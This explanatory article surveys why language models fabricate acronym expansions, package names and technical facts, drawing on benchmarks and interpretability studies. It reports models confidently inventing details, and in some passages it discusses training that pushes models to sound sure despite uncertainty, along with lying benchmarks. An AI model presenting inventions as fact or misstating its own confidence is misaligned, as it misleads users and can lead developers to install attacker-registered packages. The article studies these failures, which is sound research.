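# Why language models invent acronym expansions and technical facts, and whether they can learn to say they don't know

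## What a confident fabrication is

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Much of what they write about familiar subjects is accurate. But when asked about an obscure acronym, a little-used software package or a term from a narrow technical field, they often give an answer that is fluent, detailed and false, with no sign of doubt. Most researchers call this hallucination, a word that now also covers many other errors.

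Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *AA-Omniscience*, a paper from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Someone asks a chat assistant how MCP works with Supabase, a database service. MCP here means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A model with little knowledge of the field replies that MCP stands for "Multi-Client Persistence" and presents this as a feature of Supabase. The initials match, and the phrase sounds like something a database might offer. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the company points out that web search may not help, because a model that has misread the acronym will search for the wrong phrase.

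### Tokens, training and recall

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The same procedure produces "Model Context Protocol", the real expansion of MCP, and "Multi-Client Persistence", an invented one. The procedure has no built-in step that looks up the acronym and detects when it is missing.

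Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the text of a very large corpus well. In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to make this base model behave like an assistant, and often to reduce hallucination too. Any fact the finished model produces without a document or a search has to come from its weights. Researchers call the knowledge stored there parametric knowledge.

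*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models produce false answers because pretraining fits them to the overall distribution of language. It doesn't blame token-by-token generation, since human speakers also produce one word at a time, and it argues that the same errors would arise in a model that generated text another way.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) distinguishes between terms and entities that a model may or may not have learned about. A term is an abstract concept used in some field, such as nuclear chemistry. An entity is a particular thing, such as the conference Computational Methods in Systems Biology. Acronyms can stand for either. MCP in the Supabase question is an entity, a single published standard with an official name, so an answer about it is easy to mark right or wrong. Marking is even easier when the thing does not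 exist, because any information about it is then, as Jung and Gonen put it, hallucination by definition.

### Three conditions

A confident fabrication is specific, ungrounded and unhedged.

A confident fabrication gives a particular name, date, expansion or function. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a student bluffing on a written exam by answering "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn." They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, year and university, and none had the right title or year.

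A confident fabrication has no support in the training data or the user's prompt, and it is also false or names something that doesn't exist. These two faults usually occur together, but a claim can have only one of them, and most of the difficult cases below involve such claims.

It is unhedged when the answer attaches no doubt to the invented claim itself.

Published definitions tend to emphasize one of these conditions over the others. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently. A footnote records the objection that the alternatives, "hallucination" and "fabrication", both suggest a human mind at work. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) considers only grounding, and calls an output a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the training data or the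 input, whether or not it is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) focuses on falsity, and asks anyone who uses the word to state first which reference (a document, a database, the real world) decides what is false. Some of the confusion comes from the word's history, which the same paper describes. "Hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and only later spread to false statements in general.

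### Errors that look similar

An outdated answer is false but agrees with what the model learned in training. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, although the right answer by then is Paris. A newer document would correct the outdated answer, whereas abstention (declining to give a fact the model does not have) would prevent an invented one without adding any knowledge.

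A falsehood copied from the training data is harder to recognise, because from outside it can look exactly like an invention. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, traced the false outputs of models from 2023 and 2024 back to pretraining corpora and sorted them into three types:

- **Type A, misrecollection:** the correct fact was in the data, and the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B, wrong source data:** an incorrect fact was in the data, or a correct one that misleads outside its context.
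- **Type C, fabrication:** the data held neither, and the model over-generalised.

One error can be both A and B, since a large corpus may hold the truth and a conspiracy theory side by side.

Their results on software packages are a reason for caution about the word "invented", because a model may have read the name of a package that the public Python index doesn't list. The team asked eight models for Python code, collected the imported packages that were missing from the index, and searched for their names in pretraining corpora. They found between 38% and 72% of the names, depending on the model. Some were private modules inside a single project, and others were deprecated packages or functions that belong to a larger package. The counts are small (the 72% is 21 names out of 29), and only one of the eight models had public training data, so for the others the team searched corpora that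 the developers had plausibly used. A match also doesn't show that the model copied the name, only that it could have.

In a Type A error, the corpus contains the correct fact. For example, models often named the wrong college for US senators although the corpus included a Wikipedia article with the right one. Ravichander and colleagues reserve "fabrication" for Type C. The three conditions above cover slightly more cases, because they concern the claim the model made, not the one it missed. If the corpus never connects the senator with the false college, the model produced that claim without having learned it, even if the corpus also contains the right college.

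A model can also copy false material while it is answering. The developer Simon Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, describes a Google AI summary that presented *Encanto 2* as a real film, with a plot and release date. The details came from a wiki of fan-made ideas that the search system had passed to the model. Willison first called this a hallucination, but after readers objected, he agreed that it was not the classic kind, in which the false material comes from the model's weights alone. He also quotes Mike Caulfield, who writes on checking online claims, complaining that the word once meant "stuff made up out of nothing" and now covers any error or imperfect summary.

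In a misreading, the supplied document is right and the model misreports it. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article in which a company misses analysts' expectations and a summary in which it exceeds them. Researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination, as opposed to an extrinsic one, which the input can neither support nor refute. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models in their study, and 83 were misreadings. A reader can catch these errors by checking the article, but has no source document to check the Multi-Client Persistence answer against.

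A model can make reasoning errors even when it has all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, miscounting the letters of a word that was in the prompt.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) separate errors from hallucinations in code by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an error, because the algorithm is real and the repair is small. A program that imports torchtext.secure_tokenizers is a hallucination, because no such module exists and the import must be removed. The test carries over to prose fairly well. An editor can correct a wrong year in an answer about the Model Context Protocol, but no edit will make a description of Multi-Client Persistence true of anything. Dasu and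 colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. They call this an error if the function could meet the request on some reading, and a hallucination if the model attributes to it behaviour it lacks.

Fabrication differs from lying because the model has no belief that its statement contradicts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept. They test for lying by giving the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, then asking about the same point neutrally several times to find the answer it gives consistently. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes the same distinction, and in its experiments the intent to mislead comes from the experimenters' instructions. A fabricating model often has no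 consistent answer to contradict. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Ren and colleagues would classify the model as having no belief about the date.

The line is less clear than this suggests. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes deception about the outside world from deception about the model's own uncertainty. A confident fabrication arguably gets both wrong, because the stated fact is false and so is the confidence its tone implies. Liu and colleagues do not want to count incentive errors as hallucinations. In these errors, a model may register its own uncertainty, but training has pushed it to sound sure. Their formal definition would still include them, because it requires only that a claim be false. How many confident fabrications are incentive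 errors depends on what happens inside the model. The three conditions can't settle this because they cover only the answer and its support, not intent.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model that knows nothing about MCP guesses "Model Context Protocol". The answer is true, so it is not a fabrication, but the model produced it the same way it would produce one. Bang and colleagues would still call it a hallucination. A grader with an answer key would mark it correct and count it as knowledge. Lucky guesses distort a test less when each question has more plausible answers. Kalai and colleagues note that each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. A guessed birthday is therefore rarely right, while a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. Open-ended acronym expansions are much closer to the birthday case.

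A model can also get only the name right by luck. Dasu and colleagues report that one model recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. A package of that name exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. The name passes a check against the package index, but the description is still a fabrication because the package it describes does not exist.

Some acronyms have several real expansions, and a model can choose the wrong one without fabricating anything. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, gives the example of "DX". To a refrigeration engineer it means direct expansion, a type of cooling circuit, but a general-purpose model has little context to tell which meaning is intended. If the model answers "developer experience", a real phrase from the software industry, it has chosen the wrong meaning. It would be fabricating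 if it went on to explain what a "developer experience circuit" does in an air conditioner. The study's remedy is to put a short glossary before the question, which suits cases where the model has to choose between known meanings.

**The hedged invention.** Dasu and colleagues sort hallucinated answers by behaviour, and one of their categories is hedged compliance, in which the model warns that a package may not exist and then writes the code that uses it anyway. Liu and colleagues would look at each claim separately, because they hold that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims that need different marking. Judging claims one by one seems better. "It might stand for Multi-Client Persistence, but I don't recognise it" is a poor guess and not a confident fabrication. A single line of warning followed by an installation command and a table of options does contain confident fabrications,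 because every option in the table is a new invention stated without doubt.

A model may also answer a question about an unknown term by describing a similar one it has learned, without saying so. Each sentence can then be true of the familiar term, but the model has made up the unstated claim that the user's term means the same thing. Dasu and colleagues call this task substitution and find it the hardest behaviour to catch, because the code solves a real problem, though not the one the user asked about. Substitution is acceptable when the model discloses it. For example, they mark an answer as correct if the model says a package name looks misspelled and uses the real package.

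Confident invention was the most common of these behaviours. Of the hallucinated responses that Dasu and colleagues collected from 17 models, 66% had no caveat, 19% were hedged and 13% were substitutions. These shares are rough, because the study's automated judge agreed with human labellers on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time.

### Why narrow technical fields matter

Technical fields have many names that few people write down, so a training corpus may contain a given name only a few times or not at all. Jung and Gonen argue that models are most prone to hallucinate about such names, and that researchers can study the problem by using made-up names in place of rare real ones.

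The answers are also short and exact, which leaves little room for approximation. Jackson and colleagues designed their questions so that only an expert in the field would know the answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. "25" counts as only partially correct, and "28.0" is wrong, though it looks just as authoritative to most readers.

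The person asking usually lacks the expertise to spot a fabrication, or they would not have needed to ask. Invented details can also discourage checking. When Dasu and colleagues asked about @secure-io/sanitize, a nonexistent package for cleaning user-supplied web content, a model described it as a lightweight library from Microsoft and supplied the installation command. If an attacker has registered a package under that name, a developer who trusts the Microsoft name and runs the command will install the attacker's code.

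## Why a made-up acronym expansion looks right

Readers who don't know what an acronym stands for can still check whether an expansion matches its initials, and an invented expansion can pass that check as easily as the real one. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of RLHF, a method for training chat assistants. A model wrote that it stands for "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback". The real name is Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback, and the prompt contained the words "reinforcement learning". The false version has the right initials and gets four of the five words right, but "reward-free" is close to the opposite of the truth, since the method trains a model with rewards based on people's judgements.

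### What the letters settle

Suppose a technical field has 50 plausible words for each letter of the alphabet. A three-letter acronym then has 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 expansions that fit its letters. Most would read badly, but if one in a hundred sounds like a name an engineer might have chosen, there are 1,250 plausible expansions, and usually only one is right.

A match feels like evidence because the letters rule out most phrases. The same field has 1,300 words, which make about 2.2 billion three-word phrases, and only one in 17,576 has any given set of initials. A match would be strong evidence if the model had named the phrase without seeing the acronym, because it would be so unlikely to happen by luck. But the model has the acronym in its prompt and can pick words to fit. A match is then about as likely when the model is inventing as when it is recalling, so it hardly helps a reader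 tell which has happened. Longer acronyms make this worse. A four-letter match looks more impressive than a three-letter one, but more expansions fit the letters, 6.25 million in this field.

Real names often follow their letters only loosely, so an invented expansion can fit an acronym better than the real one. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose name stands for "Dynamic Prompting, Retrieval Augmented Generation, Contextual Selection, and Ensemble Aggregation". The A seems to come from the middle of the second item, and five other content words contribute no letter. "Domain-Aware Context Encoder", made up for this comparison, fits DACE much better, and a reader who had only the letters would probably choose it.

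### From words to letters, and from letters to words

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) traces how a model turns a phrase into an acronym, which is the reverse of expanding one. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" and checked whether it continued with W, V and Z. It gave the right letters much higher probability than the wrong ones. It could not have memorised the answers, because the researchers built all 800 phrases from random nouns.

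To find the parts responsible, the team ran the model on a phrase and replaced one component's output with what that component had produced for an altered phrase. If the model did worse, the component mattered. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. It did the task as well as before when the team kept eight of them unchanged and replaced the output of the rest with averages.

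The four most important heads, which the team named letter mover heads, copy the first letter of a word to the position of the acronym's next letter. They find the right word partly by using the letters already written. For example, after W and V, they draw mainly on "Zipper". García-Carrasco and colleagues also checked the heads' weights without using any of the phrases, and found that the heads together turn a capital letter at the start of a word into the same letter standing alone.

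Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a similar arrangement in an 18-layer research model at the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a fictional organisation, and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Their method replaces part of the model with a substitute made of features, which are units that often correspond to something a person can recognise, and then maps which features led to the answer. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated other features that promote writing that word's initial in the right position, and these in turn activated features for writing "DAG". When the team suppressed the features for one word, the features for its initial weakened too. The method doesn't explain how the model selects which word to copy from.

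In both studies, models turn a phrase into its acronym. That task has one right answer, which can be worked out from the prompt alone, so the models can do it even for nonsense. An acronym, however, has thousands of well-formed expansions, and often nothing in the prompt identifies the true one. So neither study shows how a model finds words to fit given letters, or what happens inside it when it hasn't learned the expansion. They do show that even a small model can keep track of which initial belongs in which position, and writing a well-formed expansion plausibly needs the same ability.

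Another experiment in *Circuit Tracing* is closer to recall. The research model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% probability). Ameisen and colleagues found two main routes to the answer. The words "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general, including football. Features for Michael Jordan promoted basketball and suppressed football.

If acronyms work in a similar way, the question and its subject would make technical words with the right initials more likely, whether or not the model has learned the real expansion. The real expansion would come only through a second route, from the acronym itself. Without that route, the model could still produce an answer from the question and its subject. This is a guess based on one question about a famous athlete, and it leaves out the features that mark a name as unfamiliar in some models.

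On this account, the model would arrive at the Supabase answer roughly as follows. It needs a word that starts with M and suits a database service, and "Multi" is one of perhaps 50. Once the software has added "Multi" to the text, the expansion can no longer be "Model Context Protocol". The next word has to start with C and make sense after "Multi", and "Client" does both. "Persistence" starts with P and is something databases provide. Each word reasonably continues the text before it.

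Partly knowing an expansion is often not enough to get it right. A model that gets each word right four times in five would get a whole three-word expansion right only about half the time, if its errors were independent. They aren't quite independent, because "Model Context" makes "Protocol" easier to guess, and a wrong first word like "Multi" makes the rest harder to get right.

Models sometimes get the letters wrong as well, which a reader can easily catch. They process text as tokens, and a common acronym is often a single token, so the model must have learned its spelling separately. In GPT-2, only 2,740 of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations split into three single-letter tokens, and García-Carrasco and colleagues drew their test acronyms from these. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026), a study of clinical acronyms, includes a reasoning log in which the medical model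 MedGemma generates "Pattern Recognition" as a possible meaning of PT, then rejects it because of the context, without mentioning that the letters don't fit.

### Choosing from a list

In much of the research on acronyms, a model reads a passage and chooses which expansion fits from a list of real ones, so it can choose the wrong expansion but can't invent one.

Benchmarks used to list only a few possible expansions per acronym. *Acronym Identification and Disambiguation Shared Tasks for Scientific Document Understanding* (2020) describes one with 732 acronyms and an average of 3.1 meanings each, so a random guess is right about a third of the time. GLADIS, a 2023 benchmark of general, scientific and biomedical text, lists about 200 expansions per acronym.

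*LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) tested recent open models on GLADIS without training them for the task. Its system scores all the listed expansions, passes the ten best to a language model, has the model reason about them ten times, and takes a majority vote. The best model averaged 64.5% across the three kinds of text. The best results were 80.1% on general text and only 46.9% on scientific text. Always picking the most popular expansion gets 53.2% on general text but only 12.3% on scientific text, where the names are most specialised.

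The shortlist accounts for part of the low scientific score. The scoring stage kept the right expansion among the ten only about 63% of the time, which means the language model chose correctly in roughly three-quarters of the cases where the right expansion was on the list.

In November 2026 the same team, Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, published *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, which includes results for the biomedical part of GLADIS, where each acronym has 278 listed expansions on average. In the same system, a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 10.7%, one with 4 billion scored 53.5%, and one with 26 billion scored 65.7%. The team thinks this task depends more on knowledge of the field than on reasoning. That view fits an older result, in which AcroBERT, a specialised model trained on acronyms from GLADIS, scored 69.2% on the same kind of text.

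The railway study used much shorter lists. Hribach and colleagues entered a competition in which the French national railway company supplied passages from its technical documents and 2 to 13 possible expansions for each acronym. EP, for example, had eleven, including a private siding, rainwater and a public inquiry. Their winning system combined Claude and Gemini models from 2024 and 2025, and gave them a railway glossary and, where available, solved examples of the same acronym. It reached an F1 score of 0.907, while a single model with one fixed prompt scored 0.857. F1 combines the share of the system's chosen expansions that were right with the share of all the right expansions that it chose.

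In 13.8% of the competition's training examples, none of the listed expansions was right, and the correct response was to choose none of them. One of the team's prompts told the models not to invent meanings, but the models could answer only "true" or "false" for each listed option, so they had no way to give an invented meaning. The high score is good evidence that models can use a glossary, but almost no evidence of what they would write without one.

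Haffoudhi and colleagues tested how readily models choose "none of these", using job skills rather than acronyms. Their system had to match phrases to a standard list of skills, and 813 of the 1,824 phrases had no counterpart in it. With Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the system correctly answered "none" for only 5% to 7% of these 813, depending on how it searched the list. The best model reached 39%. In most of the remaining cases, the system matched the phrase to a wrong skill. This failure is similar to fabrication because the model gives a plausible answer when it should say there is none, although the skills it chooses are real.

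### Recalling without a list

A person who asks a chat assistant about an acronym doesn't supply a list of possible expansions. Aithal and colleagues tested models under conditions closer to this. They took 2,026 sentences from the biomedical part of GLADIS, each with one acronym, and asked small general-purpose models to find and expand the acronym without the GLADIS list of expansions. The models had between about 2 and 10 billion weights, so they were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

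Apple's on-device model identified 98.8% of the acronyms but scored only about 0.60 on expanding them. Mistral 7B had the best expansion score among the general models, at 0.655. Models with extra medical training reached about 0.81, and the team concludes that general models lack the specialised knowledge that expansion requires.

The team's conclusion is probably right, but the rise from 0.655 to 0.81 doesn't measure the effect of medical training alone. The 0.81 comes from a second test of 6,299 sentences, in which the prompt already named the acronym and told the model to read the context carefully. Better evidence is that the medical models also beat general ones within that second test.

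The expansion scores measure the fraction of words in the true expansion that appear, in order, in the model's version, so they aren't percentages of correct answers either. "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback" would score 0.8 because it contains four of the five words in "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". The study counts 0.7 and above as high, so the near-misses that readers are least likely to notice can still get high scores.

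The models' confidence ratings were unreliable: when Aithal and colleagues had them rate each expansion, some gave about 98% to expansions that were completely wrong. But in one logged answer, for SP in a sentence about emergency departments, MedGemma listed some possibilities and then wrote that there was too little context to determine the meaning.

The study's overlap scores also don't distinguish invented expansions from real ones that belong to another use of the acronym. The paper's introduction describes a clinician who confused two real meanings, reading "CA" as "cardiac arrest" when it meant "cancer", and began resuscitation.

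Direct measurements of invented expansions seem scarce. The closest come from Rawte and colleagues, who made "acronym ambiguity" one of six categories of hallucination. Despite its name, the category covers imprecise expansions, such as the RLHF one, whether or not the acronym has several meanings. The team had 15 models write 75,000 passages and paid online workers to label the false sentences. About 4,300 sentences fell into the acronym category, the fewest of the six. The next smallest category, mixing up events from different times, had about 12,200.

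These counts don't show that invented expansions are rare. The prompts were *New York Times* tweets and headlines from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which seldom call for an obscure acronym. Many of the models, such as GPT-2 and T5, were already old in 2023. A more direct test would be to ask current models about acronyms from a specialised field, without a list, and sort each wrong answer by whether the phrase exists anywhere as a name. The test would also need to include acronyms with no established meaning.

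### How one invention leads to more

An answer about an acronym rarely stops at the expansion. In the Supabase example, the model went on to present Multi-Client Persistence as a feature of the product. The model predicts the next words from the text so far, including the phrase it invented, and writers who have just named a feature usually go on to explain what it does.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether an early error can lead a model into false claims that it would otherwise reject. They asked the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of that year 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. They chose questions that a model should not be able to work out in a single step. Both models nevertheless began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, and then justified what they had written. GPT-4, for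 example, answered that 9677 is not prime, because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

The team then asked the same model about each false supporting claim in a new session. This time, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 87%. For the prime numbers, the right answer to every check was "no", so a general lean towards "no" would also have raised these figures. Even so, they suggest that many of the false claims arose because the model had to support its earlier answer, not because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

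Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less for primes and 30% or less for flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because a false step early in the reasoning could lead to others. Current reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they should less often commit to a hasty "yes" or "no", but the 2023 experiment can't show how often an early false step still misleads them.

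Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing also happens in open-ended writing, but they didn't test it there. With acronyms, it would probably affect the explanation more than the expansion. GPT-4 had the information it needed to reject 13 as a factor, but a model that has never learned what MCP means has nothing to check "Multi-Client Persistence" against. The same model may have accurate information about what Supabase offers and still describe a feature that doesn't exist, because the invented name is already in the text. That name stays in the context for follow-up questions, but not in a new conversation that asks only what features Supabase has.

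## How often models describe things that do not exist

Asking a model about a made-up name is a simple way to test for fabrication. Any description of the thing is false, so lucky guesses can't distort the result, and a grader only has to check whether the model gave a description.

A program that replied "I've never heard of it" to every question would get a perfect score on this test, so a study also needs to include real names as a control. It is also hard to prove that a name refers to nothing, because no list covers everything that exists. Researchers instead search a large body of text or a package registry and treat a name as nonexistent if they can't find it there.

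### Building a supply of nonexistent names

Jung and Gonen created the nonexistent terms and entities in PhantomBench, published in June 2026, from real names in 17 categories, including diseases, legal terms, conferences, elections and accidents. They made terms by replacing half the words of a real term, sometimes with blends of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", which combines the start of "enteric" with the end of "macromolecule". They made entities by attaching a rarer phrase to a common pattern from the same category. For example, they combined "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" to invent a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

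This produced 109,573 candidate names. The researchers searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, an open corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 (28%) that appeared at least once. After removing some names that followed overused patterns, they had 62,411, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. About three-quarters of the terms came from a single medical collection.

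Some of the names must be real, because the Dolma corpus stops in 2023 and an exact search for "constantflow element" misses "constant flow element". Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on a sample of 2,260 names. A Gemini model with Google Search identified 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Leaving out either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

Terms made entirely of real words, such as "levamisole dermatitis", are a bigger worry. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could work out a sensible meaning, but a model that did the same without a caveat would count as hallucinating. The results by category fit this concern. When asked for a meaning, the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the whole benchmark described 47% of names made from a list of diseases, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", but only 22% of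 names made from another medical list, such as "Clutterine". New words may also be easier to recognise as unfamiliar, so the difference doesn't show how many descriptions were reasonable readings.

Invented package names can be miscounted, even though they look easier to check because a public registry lists everything that the standard installation command can fetch. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) first compared names with lists from 2025. When he checked them against the live registries in November 2026, every model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth. Some of the names he had wrongly counted as invented belonged to packages that appeared after the lists were made. Many more came from correct code, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the import statement.

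A name can also appear in a corpus without referring to anything. In early 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real by that April, although at least one of the preprints stated that its contents were made up. A corpus search would now count bixonimania as existing. A model that describes it may be copying a false source rather than fabricating.

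### What a question assumes

Jung and Gonen asked six open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, about every name in PhantomBench, and tested 17 more models on samples. Each question was about whether the named thing existed, what it meant, or when or where it began or happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified an answer as an abstention if the model expressed doubt, asked for context or pointed out a problem with the question, and as a hallucination if the model gave information about the thing as though it were real. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions that led to a hallucination. On a test set of 120 answers, Gemini agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

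On average, the six models treated a nonexistent thing as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Gemma 3 12B raised both averages, with rates of 46.5% and 86.7%, but the rate also more than doubled among the other five, from 10.2% to 22.8%. Across the four basic kinds of question, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

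Several newer models show a wider gap. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, on a sample of 1,060 made-up terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
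| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained 41.6% of them when asked what they meant. The second question assumes the term has a meaning. In ordinary writing, an explanation usually follows such a question, and a model can supply one without addressing whether the term exists. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when the question assumes the thing exists.

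Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When was X first identified?" also assumes that X exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B accepted that assumption for under 1% of the terms, compared with the 14% it accepted as real when asked directly. Jung and Gonen suggest that the kind of answer also matters, because a question about meaning allows more plausible replies than one about a date.

The low rates on direct questions may also make the models look better than they are. The right answer to every existence question about a made-up name is "no", so a model biased towards "no" does well without recognising anything. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found this bias in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, when they took the assumptions out of questions and asked models whether each one was true. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, working without documents,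 rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, it accepted 74% of the true ones. So models do express doubt when asked directly, but they also doubt some things that are real.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that models agreed with a claim more often when the request assumed it more strongly, whether the claim was true or false. The study used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, with five requests for each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged on average, and 37% to 70% for the requests that assumed the most.

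Part of this rise may be obedience, because a request for an article supporting a claim both assumes the claim and asks the model to agree with it. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly all in reply to the requests for evidence-based writing. These claims also concerned real subjects, so a model might have learned facts that contradict them, which is less likely for claims about an invented name.

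### Fictitious terms in medical cases

A false assumption in a medical record can be one detail among many, and the user may not be asking about it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, for a study published in August 2025. Chatbots routinely explained the invented item as if it were real, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. A one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half.

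Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran a similar test on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

The size of that drop suggests that GPT-5 had some ability to question the invented details, because a general warning doesn't reveal which detail is false. Once warned, it may have picked out the unfamiliar term. Or it may have doubted everything in the case a little more, as Gemini 3 Flash did with true assumptions about cancer. The rates on invented details can't show which explanation is right, and a hospital would need to know before relying on such a prompt.

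### Larger, newer and specialised models

In PhantomBench, larger models were more reliable only up to a point. When asked what made-up terms meant, the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion weights hallucinated 22.8% of the time. The rate fell to 8.0% with 14 billion weights, then rose to 13.7% with 32 billion. When asked where a made-up entity was located or took place, the 32-billion model hallucinated more often than the smallest one, at 43.1% compared with 33.3%. Llama 3.3 70B explained 50.9% of the made-up terms, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models differ in release as well as size.

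Newer models weren't consistently better either. The three Gemini Flash models in the table got worse with each release at questions about the meaning of terms. But Gemini 3.6 Flash had a lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about the location of made-up entities (27.7% versus 40.3%).

The reasoning models tended to do well when asked directly whether a term was real and badly on the other questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B accepted 9.4% of the terms as real but explained 67.0% of them. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium lowered the share of terms it explained when asked what they meant from 54.8% to 41.0%. But the model ran out of space before finishing about a fifth of its medium-effort answers to that question, and Jung and Gonen could count only the finished ones.

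Specialised training had opposite effects in different models. These rates are averages over the four basic kinds of question:

- **MedGemma 4B**, a medical model, had a hallucination rate of 47.2% on made-up medical terms, against 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B.
- **BioMistral 7B**, another medical model, reached 76.0%, against 66.8% for the general Mistral model it builds on.
- **SaulLM 7B**, a legal model, reached 89.7% on made-up legal terms, against 63.8% for the same Mistral model.

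Training on a field's vocabulary could help a model recognise that a term doesn't belong to that field, but it also gives the model better material for inventing a definition. Buyers can't assume that a legal or medical model will invent fewer definitions than a general one.

An answer counted as an abstention can still contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included something false or nonexistent. Qwen 3 8B's answer to a question about the "Delta Air train crash" correctly expressed doubt that this was a known event, but then described an invented 2017 incident in which a derailment near Atlanta's airport briefly grounded a Delta plane. The sample is small, but it shows that the benchmark's hallucination rate leaves out some fabrication.

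### Impossible programs and nonexistent packages

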